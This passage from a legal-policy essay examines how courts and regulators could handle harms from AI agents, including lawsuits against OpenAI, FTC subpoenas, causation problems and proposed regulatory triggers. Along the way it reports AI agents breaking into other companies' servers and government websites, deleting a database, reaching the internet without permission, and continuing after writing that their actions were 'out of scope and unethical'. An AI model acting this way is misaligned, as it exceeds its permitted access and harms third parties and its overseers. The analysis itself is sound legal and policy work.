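These proposals address two problems Smuha identified with individual enforcement. A monitoring agency can find harms that individuals can't see, and an advocacy group can bring a challenge that would not be worth any one person's time. A common objection to such rights is that opponents will use them to delay projects they dislike. Environmental law limits this risk by requiring a challenger to identify a breach of the law, though a weak case can still take years.

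The right to go to court, as Smuha describes it, applies to public decisions, which leaves a gap in the private sector. When a company releases a thousand agents onto the internet, no public authority has made a decision to challenge. The right would help only if the company first needed a permit, which anyone could then contest.

### Public nuisance and the right to sue

Public nuisance is an older tool in American law for dealing with shared harms. It covers unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the general public, such as the use of a road or clean water in a river. A state official can sue without naming a victim, and a court can order the defendant to end the nuisance or pay for the repair. To sue, a private person usually has to show a special injury, different from everyone else's.

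States have begun to use public nuisance law against technology companies. In August 2026 New Mexico won an order requiring Meta to pay $567 million to abate a public nuisance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June and wants a ruling that ChatGPT is a public nuisance.

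Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI began with harm to particular people, such as children whom ChatGPT allegedly guided towards self-harm. The state broadened the case after the summer's breaches. According to Sutton's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), the state asked in September for an order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, citing systems that had hacked other companies' servers and entered government websites. OpenAI had moved the lawsuit to federal court in July, but News Service of Florida's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) says the September request was filed in a state court in Highlands County, where the case started. The judge had not ruled on the request by mid-November.

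Two lawsuits in San Francisco show how private groups are trying to get around the injury requirement. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September over the Hugging Face breach. On 12 November four other nonprofits, whose lawyers include LASST's founder, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want a court to stop all five from developing more advanced models, partly on the ground that the developers' practices create a public nuisance, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

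Both suits use California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff sue over unlawful or unfair business practices if it has lost money or property because of them. LASST claims it lost dozens of hours of staff time briefing regulators and the public about the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the November plaintiffs also claim to have diverted resources from other work.

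In 2023 California's Supreme Court held that a doctors' association could sue an insurer under the state's Unfair Competition Law because its staff had spent time responding to the insurer's policy. Time spent preparing the lawsuit doesn't count. Federal courts are stricter. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that an organisation can't create standing to sue by spending money to campaign against what the defendant did.

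Still, a few dozen staff hours are an odd proxy for the harm that worries these groups. The rule gives standing to organisations that respond to an incident, but not to the people it might have endangered. California's attorney general could bring the same claims without proving any loss.

A weakness of the nuisance theory is that almost anything harmful and widespread can be made to fit it. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not extend to the sale of lawful products. The best answer for plaintiffs is that an AI developer whose own agents break into other people's computers is doing more than selling a product, and is more like a factory that leaks into a river than a company whose customers misuse a drug. That argument works for the breaches, but not for an order against all future models, because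 most of their dangers have yet to materialise.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

A regulator can investigate before anyone has a legal case. In October 2026, the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. Curi (2026) broke the news in *Scoop*, and a spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. According to Curi's source, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and requires documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*.

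LASST would normally have to get its lawsuit past an early motion to dismiss before it could make OpenAI hand over much evidence. The FTC can demand documents first and decide later whether it has a case. It can therefore detect harms as well as enforce the law, which matters when the evidence is in a company's private logs.

The law that the FTC enforces also suits diffuse harm rather well. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

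- it causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to
- consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury
- benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

Since 1980, FTC policy has held that a small harm to a large number of people can count as substantial, and the agency doesn't have to identify a victim who noticed the harm.

The FTC has to connect the harm to consumers. Hugging Face is a company, and nobody who used ChatGPT that weekend was worse off because OpenAI's agents had broken into it. The FTC could argue that the breach put the data of Hugging Face's customers at risk. It could also argue deception if either company had promised the public safeguards it did not have, which may be why the agency asked for marketing materials. Neither theory would obviously cover a sabotaged safety experiment or a slow loss of variety in what people read.

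The penalties are also limited. For a first violation of this kind, the FTC usually can't impose a fine. It obtains an order, and the company can be fined if it breaks the order. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the agency's main way of getting money back for consumers directly through the courts. If a regulator drops an investigation, the public has no practical way to make it continue. Smuha's procedural rights would be most useful in that situation.

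### Liability when nobody intended the harm

A claimant with standing who reaches court must still fit an AI agent's act into law written for people and products. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that Anthropic itself regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

A negligence claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone intended harm, only that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused her loss. OpenAI would struggle to call the July breach unforeseeable, because its staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission in May. The type of loss is more often the obstacle, since many courts refuse to compensate financial loss that doesn't follow from injury or property damage. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that local shops could not recover the income they lost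 after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes. A car-rental firm that lost a weekend's business because an agent deleted another company's database could be refused compensation for the same reason.

Causation is harder to prove when more companies contribute to a harm. Smuha calls this the problem of many hands and finds it among the components of a system, the staff of an organisation, and the network of organisations that use the system. The PocketOS deletion involved Anthropic's model, Cursor's tool, Railway's tokens and a token that Crane had left in a file. All four may have been necessary for the deletion, so a court could at least divide the blame among the companies.

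The records office is a harder case. Suppose five companies' agents each send it 50 requests a day, bringing its daily total to 630 against a capacity of 500. Without any one company's requests, the total would be 580 and the backlog would still grow, so each company can truthfully argue that the delay would have happened without it. With only three such companies, the total would be 530, and removing any one of them would prevent the backlog. Under a strict test of causation, each of the three companies would therefore have caused the backlog, but none of the five would have, even though five companies create a larger one. Some courts ask instead whether each contribution was a substantial factor in the harm, but reasonable judges could disagree about whether 50 requests out of 630 is substantial.

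Computer-crime law creates the opposite difficulty because it requires a state of mind. The main US federal statute punishes someone who *intentionally* accesses a computer without authorisation, and California's version uses the word "knowingly". Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST alleges OpenAI's agents knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems and that its staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

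According to the complaint's account of METR's findings, some of the agents had written that what they were doing was "out of scope and unethical". The law attributes an employee's knowledge to a company, but it is unclear whether it would treat text generated by a model the same way. What the staff knew is stronger evidence. They had switched off the safeguards against hacking, and they let the test continue after an alert on 27 June. A judge could find that this was wilful blindness or merely carelessness.

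Since January 2026, California Civil Code section 1714.46 has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation and foreseeability. Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case, which for LASST includes knowledge.

OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit". Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, has not sued. LASST is seeking only an injunction, not damages. Much of the injunction would forbid what the statute already forbids, but it would still have some force because a company that breaks an injunction is in contempt of court.

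### The EU's revised product liability directive

Product liability depends on whether the product was defective, not on the defendant's state of mind. The EU's revised directive, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

The directive helps claimants who can't see inside a system. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. When several companies are liable for the same damage, each is liable for all of it, so the victim doesn't have to work out their shares.

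All this applies only to certain losses, and only human beings can claim.

| Loss | Can the person or company claim? |
|---|---|
| A patient's health worsens because a defective agent deleted her appointment | Yes |
| A defective agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes, because the data were private |
| A defective agent deletes a rental firm's bookings | No, because the firm is a company and the data were for business use |
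| A traveller pays for a taxi because the rental firm has lost her booking | No, because her loss is purely financial |
| Everyone waits three days longer for documents | No |

National law may still compensate some of these losses. But the directive leaves out business data and financial loss, which made up nearly all the damage in the incidents of 2026. A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. A company whose unreleased model escapes from a test would surely try this defence, and the argument would resemble the dispute over the AI Act's research exemption.

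### Dividing liability by market share

Courts have occasionally let a victim recover damages without proving which company harmed her. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court heard a case about DES, a drug that doctors had prescribed to pregnant women and that later caused cancer in some of their daughters. About 200 companies had sold it, and after decades a daughter usually couldn't find out whose pills her mother had taken. The court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug and made each company liable in proportion to its market share.

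The same approach could divide the cost of harm from unidentified agents. Suppose agents do $1 million of damage to public websites and nobody can tell whose agents they were. If three companies run 50%, 30% and 20% of all agents, they would pay $500,000, $300,000 and $200,000.

This would be fair for DES, because every company sold essentially the same drug, but agents differ in how often they cause damage. If the smallest company's agents cause damage six times as often as the others', they cause 60% of it, but the company pays only 20% and would have little reason to improve them. A court could fix this by weighting each company's share by its agents' measured error rate, but companies don't now publish those figures. Courts have also rarely extended the *Sindell* rule to other products.

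Market-share liability helps when it is unclear who caused a harm, but not when it is unclear who suffered it. In the DES cases, for example, the daughters knew that they were ill. For a harm spread across a whole county, a public authority would have to sue on everyone's behalf and estimate the loss.

Liability rules cannot deter a company from risking more than it can pay. Anthropic warned investors in November that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the insurance industry to cover, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint, which quotes the company's filing. Harms on that scale require legal rules that apply before the harm occurs.

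### New triggers

A law that applies before harm occurs needs a trigger that someone can check in advance. Four possible triggers fit AI agents better than a decision about a person does. The table applies a possible version of each to three of the cases already described.

| Trigger | Possible rule | PocketOS deletion | Hugging Face breach | Software that raises a city's rents by 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
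| Action | Approval or a delay before an agent does something irreversible or uses an administrator's powers | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Asset | Extra controls on agents that can change listed systems | Not covered | Covered only if the list includes major software platforms | Not covered |
| Number of copies | Registration for anyone who runs more than 500 agents at once | Not covered | Covered, since about 700 agents took part according to LASST | Covered only if each landlord's installation counts as a copy |
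| Combined effect | Duties for every contributor once a measured total passes a limit | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, if someone measures it |

A rule based on actions has to define "irreversible", which is difficult. Nobody can unsend an email, but requiring approval for every email would make agents far less useful. Legislators could avoid most of the vagueness by listing specific acts, such as deleting a backup, creating a new credential or publishing a software package. The list would go out of date, so a regulator would need power to amend it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development in Britain and an updated legal framework for agents.

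Approval also takes a lot of staff time. If a company's agents perform 10,000 listed acts a day and each takes a minute to review, the company needs about 21 full-time reviewers, who will probably soon approve everything. For many of these acts, a compulsory delay takes less staff time. Railway's 48-hour hold on website deletions, for example, needed no reviewer.

Rules based on assets are clearer, because a power station is either on the list or not. They may burden harmless uses, such as an agent that only reads a waterworks' meters, but a legislature can limit the rules to agents with permission to change something. A more serious defect is that damage often starts in a system that isn't listed. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through an internal software tool that no legislator would have thought to name. Supporters can reply that the operator of a listed system should also have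 to control agents on any outside service that could disable it. NIS2 already requires operators to consider the security of their suppliers.

Counting copies addresses a danger that inspections of a single agent miss, but the count reveals little about what the copies do. A translation service might run 100,000 harmless copies, while ten agents with access to a bank's servers could do enormous damage. A company could also split its fleet among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. These are good reasons not to base heavy duties on the number of copies, but much weaker objections to requiring a company to register its fleet, count the fleet's actions on outside systems and give it identifiers, with related companies counted together. The records office needs this information for its assessment.

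A trigger based on combined effect is the closest to the harm but has the weakest link to any one company. Critics can ask why a careful developer should face a duty because its competitors flooded the same office. The best reply is that a limit on the total can apply without blaming anyone, as a halt in stock trading does. The records office could reserve enough capacity for the public's 380 requests and divide the remaining 120 among the five companies. Each company would have to cut its requests from 50 a day to 24, even if all of them had been lawful.
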